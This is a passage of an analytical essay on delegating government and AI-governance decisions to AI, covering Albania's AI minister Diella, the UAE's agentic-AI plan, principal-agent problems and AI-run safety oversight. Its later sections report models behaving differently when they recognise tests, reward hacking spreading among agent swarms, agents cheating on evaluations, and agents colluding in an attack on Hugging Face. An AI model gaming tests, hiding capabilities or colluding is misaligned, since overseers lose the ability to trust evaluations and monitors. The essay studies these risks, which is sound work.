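If these objections succeed, people might have a right to a human judge even when a machine would judge better. Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago rejects such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines the possible grounds for it, including accuracy, the chance to take part and the need for reasons, and finds that well-designed software can often meet these needs and that human decisions often fail to. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets proper standards of accuracy and fairness. A Colombian asylum seeker in Miami whose judge rarely grants asylum would benefit far more from that right than from a right to a human decision.

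Huq's proposal suits cases where someone can measure calibration. For disputed questions of law, the available measures are agreement with other judges and the approval of a panel, and both share the weaknesses of Hasday's and Volokh's tests. Huq's proposal also leaves out responsibility. The "Non-Delegable Core" that Engin and colleagues propose would keep decisions about liberty with people who can be punished or removed.

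Judges are an awkward example for this view, because democracies protect them from being punished for their rulings. An American federal judge keeps the job for life unless Congress impeaches and removes her. A higher court can overrule her, but it could overrule an AI system just as easily. The remaining difference is that a judge who sends a man to prison for 20 years can be blamed for what she did to him, and she knows it. Software can't be blamed in that way, and the official who bought it never considered the man's case.

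How much this matters probably depends on the decision. Few people would want a judge to agonise over an unpaid phone bill, but many would think it wrong to imprison someone without a human deciding that he deserved it. A legislature could reasonably let software issue payment orders that the debtor can cancel by objecting, and leave prison sentences to judges. It would then have to accept that two people who committed the same crime may get very different sentences, or find another way to make judges more consistent, such as having them write down their own sentence before seeing the one the software would have given.

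## Albania's AI minister and the Emirates' AI agents: delegation announced before the evidence

Volokh would require an AI system to win a contest before it could work as a judge. Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced government roles for AI without presenting evidence that the systems could do the work well. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in September 2025, more than a year before the government was ready to start building the procurement software the system was supposed to run. In April 2026 the UAE announced that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of actions on their own, would take over half of its federal government's work within two years.

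### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians request official documents. On 11 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet, in charge of overseeing all public procurement, from roads to hospital equipment. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he promised tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" because Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He gave no details of human oversight or of safeguards against manipulation.

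The problem he wanted to solve is real. Several former ministers are in prison or on trial, and the European Commission has repeatedly called corrupt procurement a major obstacle to Albania joining the European Union.

Article 3 of the president's decree appointing Rama prime minister makes him directly responsible for Diella. That keeps a human in charge, but Diella's title of minister may confuse people about whom to blame. One Facebook user predicted that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella". This would reverse Elish's moral crumple zone, with a machine taking the blame for people.

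*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still technically a chatbot five months after its appointment. It had addressed parliament from a screen, but the IT expert Besmir Semanaj saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The actor whose face and voice it uses was suing the government, saying she had agreed to their use only for the chatbot. The government disputes this. The same month, the World Governments Summit in Dubai chose Diella from more than 1,500 entries for an award for forward-looking innovation.

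The government has since become more specific and less ambitious. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. On 10 November Rama was still talking in Paris about procurement done entirely with AI, according to the headline of 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A week later, in a video message, Diella introduced a new procurement model in which technology will support every step but people will make the decisions (24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

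The government's account of the launch, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, quotes Rama as saying that work on the new electronic system was ready to begin. Diella is to supervise how technical specifications are drafted, price ceilings calculated and bids evaluated. If officials really do make the decisions, this is decision support. But the original promise depended on taking decisions away from people who might accept a bribe, and those people will now keep making them.

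### What could have supported the promise

No test could have shown that tenders would be entirely free from corruption. By the calculation used for hurricanes, 300 tenders with no successful rigging would still allow a failure rate of about 1 per cent. Even that estimate is too optimistic, because people who want to rig a tender, unlike storms, will look for whatever the test missed.

The government could have tested the more modest claim that Diella would make rigging rarer. It could have first run the system on old tenders, including some that courts had found corrupt, and counted how many of the corrupt ones it flagged and how many honest ones it flagged by mistake. This test would cover only the kinds of corruption that somebody had already caught. The government could also have paid a team to attack mock tenders by slanting the specifications, falsifying a firm's records or hiding instructions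 to the AI in a bid document. It could then have introduced the system in a randomly chosen half of the public bodies that run tenders, and compared the two halves on the prices they paid and the complaints that reviewers upheld.

Rama's speech in November included figures that could form part of a baseline. In 2012, 31 per cent of procurement procedures were direct negotiations without competition, and last year 2.4 per cent were. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania made a lot of progress before any AI evaluated a bid, and Diella would have to improve on that.

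However, the figures measure competition rather than honesty. A firm that has arranged to win can ask two friends to submit higher bids, and the tender will then count as competitive. Rama also compared procurement scandals to the one failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 others succeed. But patients usually know when an operation has gone badly, whereas a well-rigged tender looks like an honest one, so we can infer little from the number of scandals about how many tenders are rigged.

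### Why an evaluator that takes no bribes is not enough

Software has no use for a bribe, but the people who set its task do. Suppose a town wants to resurface a road. Firm A asks €1 million and has 8 years' experience, while Firm B asks €1.2 million and has 12. The price score is the lowest price divided by the firm's own price, and the experience score is the firm's years divided by the highest number of years. The result depends on how many points each score is worth:

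| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price 80 points, experience 20 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Price 50 points, experience 50 | 83.3 | 91.7 |

An official who has taken a bribe from Firm B only has to choose equal weights, and even an incorruptible evaluator will award Firm B the contract. The evaluator's accurate arithmetic will make the result look legitimate. How much weight to give experience is a value judgment, so it would be hard to prove that the official chose wrongly. Diella might help by flagging weights that are unusual for that type of contract, unless someone has told it to ignore them.

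People could also manipulate the new system through its data. It will keep a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers. This will save honest firms a lot of paperwork, but anyone who can change an entry in a register could make a rival look ineligible.

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella, manages the state's IT systems and public databases. In December 2025 a court put senior AKSHI officials under restrictions, including house arrest, during a corruption investigation. Prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two technology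 company owners. As of August 2026 none of the four had been indicted, the investigation was continuing, and courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and nothing in the case suggests that anyone tampered with it. But the allegations show that even if a tender's evaluator is honest and can't be intimidated, people can still intimidate the bidders. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him so that he would drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

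Rama could fairly reply that software leaves fewer people worth bribing and can record every step. That is an advantage if a body outside AKSHI controls the record. Otherwise, as with Volokh's AI judges, one person with access to the program could corrupt every decision it makes.

Procurement is also one of the few uses of AI to which the argument for independent central banks might apply. Politicians promise fair tenders and are later tempted to favour their allies, so they could make the promise credible by giving the decision to someone they can't influence. But the prime minister is directly responsible for Diella, and a government agency runs it. The public therefore has someone to hold responsible, but the system has much less independence than a governor of the Federal Reserve. Parliament could try to achieve both accountability and independence by putting the system under an independent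 procurement body, with rules that only a new law could change.

### Half of a government in two years

The UAE's plan covers far more work than Albania's. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, says that half of the government's sectors and services will move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". On 25 November 2026 the cabinet approved a strategy with these targets, as listed in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*:

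| Target | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agentic AI supports 50% of operations, services and procedures | Adoption |
| 80,000 federal employees receive training | Preparation |
| At least 90% of agentic AI models and systems run on secure government infrastructure | Security |
| Operations and the development of strategies take at least 50% less time | Speed |
| The quality and accuracy of government outputs improve by 90% | Accuracy |

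The cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can build and run agents and share the ones that work. Two days later the government announced its first 17 partners (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*), including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). From March 2027 the public will be able to request government services in their own words through an agent called Mira.

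The UAE government has a reasonable case for moving quickly. It has been digitising its services for 20 years, and in 2025 it handled more than 308 million digital transactions, with 92 per cent customer satisfaction for priority services, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Slow government harms people too, for example when a business can't open while it waits for a licence. Many of the tasks are presumably simple, such as finding the right form and filling it in with information the state already has. The plan also introduces agents in phases, subject to "continuous performance and impact assessment". Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister running the project, says in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) that AI frees up people's time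 rather than replacing them.

Officials have described the human role in several ways. In January, before the plan, the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that responsibility and authority in AI-assisted lawmaking must remain "firmly human" (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)). In April the prime minister wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time" (quoted in Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026)). By August the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026)). The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on the official portal, describes systems that make decisions and carry out "authorised tasks", with human support "when needed".

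These descriptions could all be accurate for different tasks. An agent that fills in an application helps the applicant, while one that refuses a residence permit exercises delegated authority. Both count towards the 50 per cent target, so the target doesn't show how much authority the government is handing over. The cabinet also has 32 AI advisors that assess proposals and recommend what to do, which is decision support as long as ministers have the time and willingness to disagree with them.

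### Speed, accuracy and justice

Most of the targets concern how much AI the government uses and how fast it works. A permit office could halve its processing time from 20 days to 10 while its wrongful refusals rose from 4 to 6 per cent of applications. With 50,000 applications a year, it would meet the speed target and wrongly refuse 1,000 more people.

The accuracy target should catch this, but its meaning is unclear. An office that gets 90 per cent of its decisions right can't become 90 per cent more accurate, because it would have to get 171 per cent of them right. The government may mean that errors should fall by 90 per cent, which would take this office from 10 errors in every 100 decisions to 1. In May, Al Gergawi said he wanted complex decisions to be ten times faster and set a target of a 100 per cent improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions, which on the same reading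 would mean no errors. The announcements don't give current error rates, without which nobody can tell whether the government has met either accuracy target.

For routine services, independent reviewers could measure them cheaply by checking random samples of decisions made before and after the change. Complex policy decisions are harder to score, for the same reasons that legal judgments are.

Even a well-measured accuracy target would leave out justice, including whether mistakes fell mainly on one group, whether people received reasons, and whether they could get a wrong decision corrected. The first phase includes services for residents, many of whom are foreigners who need a permit to stay in the country. Someone who loses a permit by mistake may have to leave before an appeal succeeds.

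These gaps are more serious because the government assesses ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI and links employees' training to promotion. According to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry has a team, headed by the minister, that both carries out the change and sets the indicators for evaluating it. A minister who withdrew an agent because it was making bad decisions would miss the adoption target. Amsterdam's officials, by contrast, knew before their pilot that they would have to cancel it if they couldn't correct the bias.

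### The principal-agent problem

Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr analyse such plans with principal-agent theory in *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025). In this theory, a principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, such as an official or a contractor. The agent usually knows more about the work and may have different goals, and the principal can't watch everything the agent does. The principal therefore checks results, offers rewards and keeps the power to dismiss the agent.

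An AI system fits parts of this model well. Its actions matter to the principal, who often can't see what produced them. Wuttke and colleagues do not think it has interests of its own, but biased data or a badly specified goal can still make its outputs differ from what the government wants. In more extreme recent cases, AI agents have got round their restrictions.

The model's assumption that the principal sets the terms fits less well. A government often has to accept a vendor's standard product, and it loses bargaining power once its own experts have left. Wuttke and colleagues draw here on the "competence-control dilemma" described by the political scientist Kenneth Abbott and colleagues, in which a principal wants a capable agent, but a more capable agent is harder to monitor or overrule.

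Besides contestability, they identify two problems for governments that delegate to AI: assessability, which is whether the government can understand and evaluate the system's decisions, and dependency, which is whether the government could still do without the system. The three problems make each other worse, since an agency without its own experts will struggle both to assess the system and to hear appeals against it.

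### Taking the work back

Canada's impact levels reflect whether an agency can undo a single decision. But an agency that depends on an AI system can become unable to take back the delegation itself, even if each decision is easy to correct.

Suppose 100 officials each decide 10 permit applications a day. An AI system takes over all 1,000, and after a few years only 30 people still know how to do the work. If the system then develops a serious fault and is switched off, those 30 can decide only 300 applications a day. The other 700 go undecided, which adds up to 14,000 in a month of 20 working days. The minister may reasonably conclude that a faulty system does less harm than no system, and leave it running.

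The UAE intends to keep and retrain its staff, which should make this less likely. But a permit officer who supervises agents for five years may forget how to judge a difficult application, and new recruits may never learn. The government also wants its 80,000 employees to be able to do the work of 800,000. If it uses that capacity to take on new work, going back to doing everything by hand would require it to hire hundreds of thousands of people or choose which services to drop.

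FedAI reduces some kinds of dependence on vendors. Running most of the models on government infrastructure makes it harder for a company to cut off access or see sensitive data, and having 17 partners should help the government avoid relying on one supplier. But having several partners helps only if they can replace each other. If one provides the cloud, another the database and a third the model, a service may depend on all three. Sharing agents between ministries saves money, but it also spreads an agent's faults to every ministry that uses it.

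Once agents decide every application, the government also loses its baseline, because the only human results left for comparison come from earlier years, when the rules and the applicants were different. It could then no longer tell whether the agents do better than its officials would, which was the reason for trusting them. Al Gergawi's plan also moves half of the government's internal operations to agents, including internal audit, so some of the checking may depend on the same technology as the work it checks.

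An agency could protect itself by having officials decide a random 5 per cent of applications without AI. In the example, that is 50 a day, enough work for five people. They would keep their skills and could train others, and reviewers could use their decisions as a current baseline for judging the system's. The agency could also switch the system off for a day every few months and measure how much work its staff can handle. Both measures would slow the service slightly, so a ministry under pressure to meet targets for speed and adoption has little reason to try them.

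Someone must also have the authority to withdraw the delegation. Tucker's central bank answers to an elected legislature that can change its mandate. The UAE's Federal National Council is only advisory, so the leaders who promised to be first in the world would also decide whether to stop.

### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues expect these problems to produce what they call "failure by success". Early uses of AI save time and money, so people approve and the government uses more of it. The government then comes to depend on AI, its decisions become harder to understand or challenge, and the public starts to feel it has lost control.

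They tested part of this idea in a preregistered survey experiment in the United Kingdom. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions of how a government might work, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and bail. For each subject, chance determined which of these versions the participant saw:

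1. Officials do the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes.
2. AI does the work faster and more cheaply.
3. AI brings the same benefits, but the state has lost the staff who could check or replace it.
4. AI brings the same benefits, but people can hardly challenge its decisions.
5. AI brings the same benefits, but nobody understands how it decides.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same amount.

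Compared with the version about officials, reading only about AI's benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71 and the sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Adding a problem raised the sense of losing control much further, to 5.43 for dependency and assessability and 5.36 for contestability, and reduced trust to below its level in the version about officials. In the dependency version, 81.6 per cent of participants were above the middle of the scale for loss of control, compared with 45.4 per cent in the version about officials. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of those who read about one of the problems wanted the state to use less AI.

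The results suggest that people can welcome faster service and still feel less in control because of it. They are weaker evidence that learning about a risk destroys trust, because the descriptions went well beyond stating a risk. In the tax version about dependency, the system had already made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, and nobody left in the office could find the cause. The version about contestability described the tax office as "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". A human-run office that had lost its experts and ignored appeals might have upset participants just as much, but the experiment did not test one.

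The study also could not show failure by success developing over time, because participants read about the benefits and the problems together, within minutes. A real public would use a service for years and might get used to depending on it. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the participants were not a random sample of the population.

Above all, the experiment measures attitudes rather than legitimacy. People might feel in control of a system that nobody could switch off because the assistant is friendly, or distrust a well-supervised one because of a vivid news story. The Emirati government's 92 per cent satisfaction rate has the same limitation. It is good evidence that people like the digital services they already use, but not that AI agents should have authority over them.

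## AI systems that help govern AI: when the system may know it is being tested

The UAE's plan covers internal audit, so some of its AI agents may check the work of others. AI companies and their regulators also face the choice of whether to use AI to oversee AI, but on a larger scale. They have to decide which models need thorough safety testing, what to test for and how much risk to accept, and the models keep changing. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo expects them to delegate more and more of this work to AI. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, he looks for guidance in American administrative law, the rules that courts and Congress have developed to control government agencies.

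### Rules for controlling experts

Congress creates agencies to deal with subjects that legislators lack the time or expertise to manage. But an agency tends to know more than its overseers and may stop serving the public, for example by siding with the industry it regulates. Caputo thinks capable AI systems will raise the same principal-agent problem.

One of his examples is setting a risk threshold, the point at which an AI company must give a model a full safety evaluation. Suppose a company gives each new model a quick test of its knowledge of dangerous biology. A full evaluation costs $2 million, and the company estimates that releasing a dangerous model without one would cause $1 billion in harm. By the cost-loss rule for evacuations, a full evaluation is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2 per cent ($2 million divided by $1 billion). An AI system could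 study earlier models and estimate which score on the quick test corresponds to that chance.

Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. The instruction "Order a full evaluation when the chance of danger exceeds 0.2 per cent" would give the AI system such a principle. "Manage risk responsibly" would give it very little guidance, but might still satisfy an American court. Caputo points out in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that no delegation has failed this test since the New Deal. A company would do better to adopt Tucker's stricter demand for an objective that outsiders can monitor.

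Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. In 2022 the Court used it to strike down a federal plan to cut emissions by shifting electricity generation to cleaner sources. In the example, a general instruction to set thresholds would not allow the AI system to change the $1 billion figure. Raising the harm figure to $10 billion would lower the threshold to 0.02 per cent, and the company would have to evaluate many more models. Someone with the authority to decide how much danger the public should bear would have to choose the figure or explicitly let the system choose it.

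Judges usually can't redo an agency's scientific work, but they can check whether the agency considered the important evidence and gave reasons for its decision. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges didn't need expertise in car safety to notice this. Similarly, a reviewer might notice that the AI system had ignored an earlier model that did badly on the quick test but turned out to be dangerous.

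An agency must also give its true reasons, rather than ones it made up later to defend itself. This is hard to enforce with AI because a model's stated reasons don't always determine its decisions.

Finally, an agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments from the public and respond to them. Biologists might use such a process to tell the company that its quick test leaves out an important skill. But the process can be very slow. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air changed only one number, yet it took three years and drew 700,000 comments. AI companies release models far more often, so they could consult the public about the method for setting thresholds but not about each model.

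Caputo takes two positions on who should set risk thresholds. He first suggests that people might have to design "critical risk thresholds" themselves, or closely supervise an AI system that does, because lives depend on them. Elsewhere, he calls it reasonable to delegate the setting of thresholds for full evaluations, as long as the AI system has clear guidance and follows a proper process. An accountable person might still have to approve the result. These positions are compatible if people decide how much risk is acceptable and the system works out which evaluation score corresponds to it. If a person must approve the threshold, the arrangement is decision support, but automation bias could make the approval a formality.

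The legal doctrines also depend on courts that can strike down an agency's decision. A company that adopted these doctrines would have to give someone independent the power to reject the system's threshold.

### Making government easier to understand

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo describes administration as gathering information, finding possible responses, predicting their consequences, and learning which consequences the public wants. Most of this is technical work that expertise helps with, but deciding which consequences are desirable is a value choice.

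In practice, the people who oversee an agency often can't separate its value choices from its science. During the Supreme Court's deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge who does this defers to the agency on both. Caputo thinks administrative law has faced this problem since 1887, because governments need expertise to deal with new technology, but expertise makes their decisions harder for outsiders to follow. He reads the Court's recent decisions, including the one that let presidents fire the heads of independent agencies, as attempts to return power to institutions that the public can understand and blame. He agrees with the Court about the problem but thinks its solution makes government less capable.

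He hopes AI can make agencies easier to scrutinise without making them simpler. It could translate technical analysis into plain language, point out the assumptions that matter most, and let a judge or a citizen ask questions about a record of thousands of pages. In the threshold example, it could show that the result depends heavily on the $1 billion figure and hardly at all on the choice of statistical method, so the public would know which part of the decision to debate.

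Caputo proposes three legal changes to go with this. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Because a system's record may not carry over to a new version, an important enough update would require the agency to repeat a formal process. Under "deference to audit", courts would trust an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited it against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so this would take much less work than reviewing them individually. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025, 445 of them "high-impact".

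Courts might defer to a bad audit. Australia's Ombudsman checked Robodebt's written rules and found them sound, and ministers then quoted him to defend the scheme. Courts that deferred to audits would have protected Robodebt, unless the audit standard had required someone to compare a sample of debts with real payslips.

### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Two recent tests of AI models as researchers produced very different results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. For each problem, a model or a human expert described experiments in words. A separate AI system, the same in every run, then wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results, which separated judgement about experiments from skill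 at programming. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem, and used the best attempt as the baseline. They then compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score, so a model that needed half as much as the expert counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

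Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the best experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models also benefited from having a reliable score to aim for, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts in this comparison had been able to see their scores.

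In TasteVal, somebody had already chosen the problem, whereas *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could recognise which research was worth doing. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI system, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77 per cent of the time.

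The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50. Claude Opus 5, which had roughly matched the best experts on those four TasteVal problems, scored near chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

Part of the problem was that models misjudged what the researchers cared about. Each proposal responded to a question, and models often focused on how well it answered that question, even though the instructions said not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, much worse than guessing. A better prompt might fix some of this. When Baig and colleagues removed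 the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

The human scores are not a very firm standard either. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Before the discussions, they agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could revise their answers after a discussion and the models could not. The reply was that varying how much a model reasons is a more principled way to test it. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 per cent to 60, but it didn't help the other models consistently. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

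TasteVal gave models feedback after each experiment and scored real outcomes, while TASTE gave no feedback and scored agreement with people. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of choosing what to study.

Other research is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found almost the reverse, with models matching researchers on broad directions but falling far behind on concrete approaches. However, *IdeaTaste* scored the models' proposals by how closely they resembled what researchers went on to publish, so a good idea that nobody else had would have scored badly.

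To find out whether a model can do a particular job, an agency has to test it on that job. Estimating which quick-test score indicates danger resembles the work in TasteVal, if the company later learns which models were dangerous. Deciding which dangers to test for is closer to TASTE. The LessWrong writer frmsaul makes a similar distinction in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026). People can delegate tasks with an easily checked numerical result even to systems they don't trust, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

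### When a system recognises the test

That advice assumes that a good score reflects good work. Unlike weather models, language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and they may behave differently when they do.

Suppose a system passes 300 safety tests without a failure. By the calculation used for rare hurricane failures, its true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. But suppose it recognises some of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Those tests reveal nothing about how it behaves when it takes a case to be real, which leaves fewer tests that count:

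| Share of tests the system recognises | Tests that count | Upper bound on failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
| Half | 150 | 2% |
| 90% | 30 | 10% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

The agency can't be sure which row applies, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes an incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test in July, a Claude model acted against a real software project, although the institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they misbehaved less often, but their outputs more often described the scenario as a test. The lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't show whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

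When the institute separately asked the original model about such behaviour, the model often answered that the behaviour would be harmful. Yet it misbehaved no less when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. An agency therefore can't rely on a model's answers about what it would do.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to consider that absence alongside its findings on test awareness. OpenAI also tracks "verbalized metagaming", its term for when a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it.

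A system that aims for a high score can also build a good record without doing good work. In TasteVal, about a third of the invalid submissions broke the rules by training on data reserved for checking the results. Jaffe and Sherburn report no cheating in the official submissions of the current leading models. But the auditor that looked for cheating was based on Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, and people then confirmed the submissions it flagged. If Opus 5.5 fails to recognize some kind of cheating, the audit could have missed it.

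The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is only his impression, but if he is right, an agency that uses AI to grade the model's work could mistake persuasive writing for correct decisions, as Volokh's panel could.

Tests are harder to hide in AI governance than in routine administration. A benefits agency can mix test cases with thousands of real claims, and a system would struggle to tell them apart. A company sets risk thresholds much less often, so it has few real decisions to hide a test among. The system might also be setting a threshold for its own successor, and nobody knows whether that would affect its judgement.

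### From one agent to many

An agency that adopts AI will often run many copies at once, and a test of one copy may not predict how they behave together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheating did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

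Suppose an agency tests agents separately, finds that 2 per cent of them cheat, and puts 256 to work. It would expect about five to cheat. But if half of the agents have a cheating neighbour, by Vaid's figures about 59 would cheat (128 × 0.44 + 128 × 0.02). An accurate test of single agents could therefore greatly underestimate cheating in the group. Rates in the agency's own work might be very different, so it would have to test the agents together, in the arrangement it plans to use.

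Something similar happened outside a laboratory study in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

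AI monitors are also less useful when they share faults. If three monitors each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, all three will miss only 0.1 per cent. If they are copies of one model and miss the same errors, 10 per cent will get past all of them, and the agency gains nothing from the second and third. Monitors from different developers should do better, but they learn from much of the same text and probably miss some of the same errors.

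### Inspecting and rerunning the system

Human officials also behave better when an inspector is watching, and nobody can look inside their heads. But an agency can keep a complete record of what an AI system did and, as with an AI judge, rerun a case with one fact changed. No inquiry could rerun Robodebt's officials with different legal advice, whereas the UK institute could use replays to find out whether telling the model that its target was real made any difference.

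Caputo similarly suggests in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that monitoring a model's written reasoning and using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could give people a better guarantee than they have ever had about human agencies. His later article treats this as more speculative than audits. If such methods became reliable, a court could check whether a system had relied only on legally relevant considerations, instead of mainly checking whether the agency had followed the right procedure.

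In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from American sentencing tools to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and doubts that inspection will be enough for the most capable systems. A court could order a company to reveal a secret formula like the one in COMPAS, a sentencing tool, and a statistician could then check it. But Rost argues that disclosure helps much less when a system adjusts its behaviour to the evaluation, even if overseers have full access to its training logs and weights, the numbers that determine its output. His evidence is limited because he rated all six arrangements himself, and the most capable systems in his sample also had the weakest oversight institutions.

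I think the ability to rerun a system is still an advantage over human officials, partly because it lets an agency study test awareness. The agency could give the system the same case in an obviously artificial form and in a form copied from real files. If the system never fails on the artificial version but fails 4 per cent of the time on the realistic one, the agency knows not to rely on the first result. Equal failure rates would be somewhat reassuring, although the system may have recognised both versions as tests.

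A company could also check a risk threshold without relying on the AI system's reasons, by giving full evaluations to a random sample of models that scored below it. If two out of 50 were dangerous, the threshold would almost certainly be too high. But confirming that the rate was below 0.2 per cent would require testing about 1,500 models and finding none dangerous, and no company releases nearly that many. Even then, the result would hold only if none of those models had recognised the evaluation and hidden what it could do.
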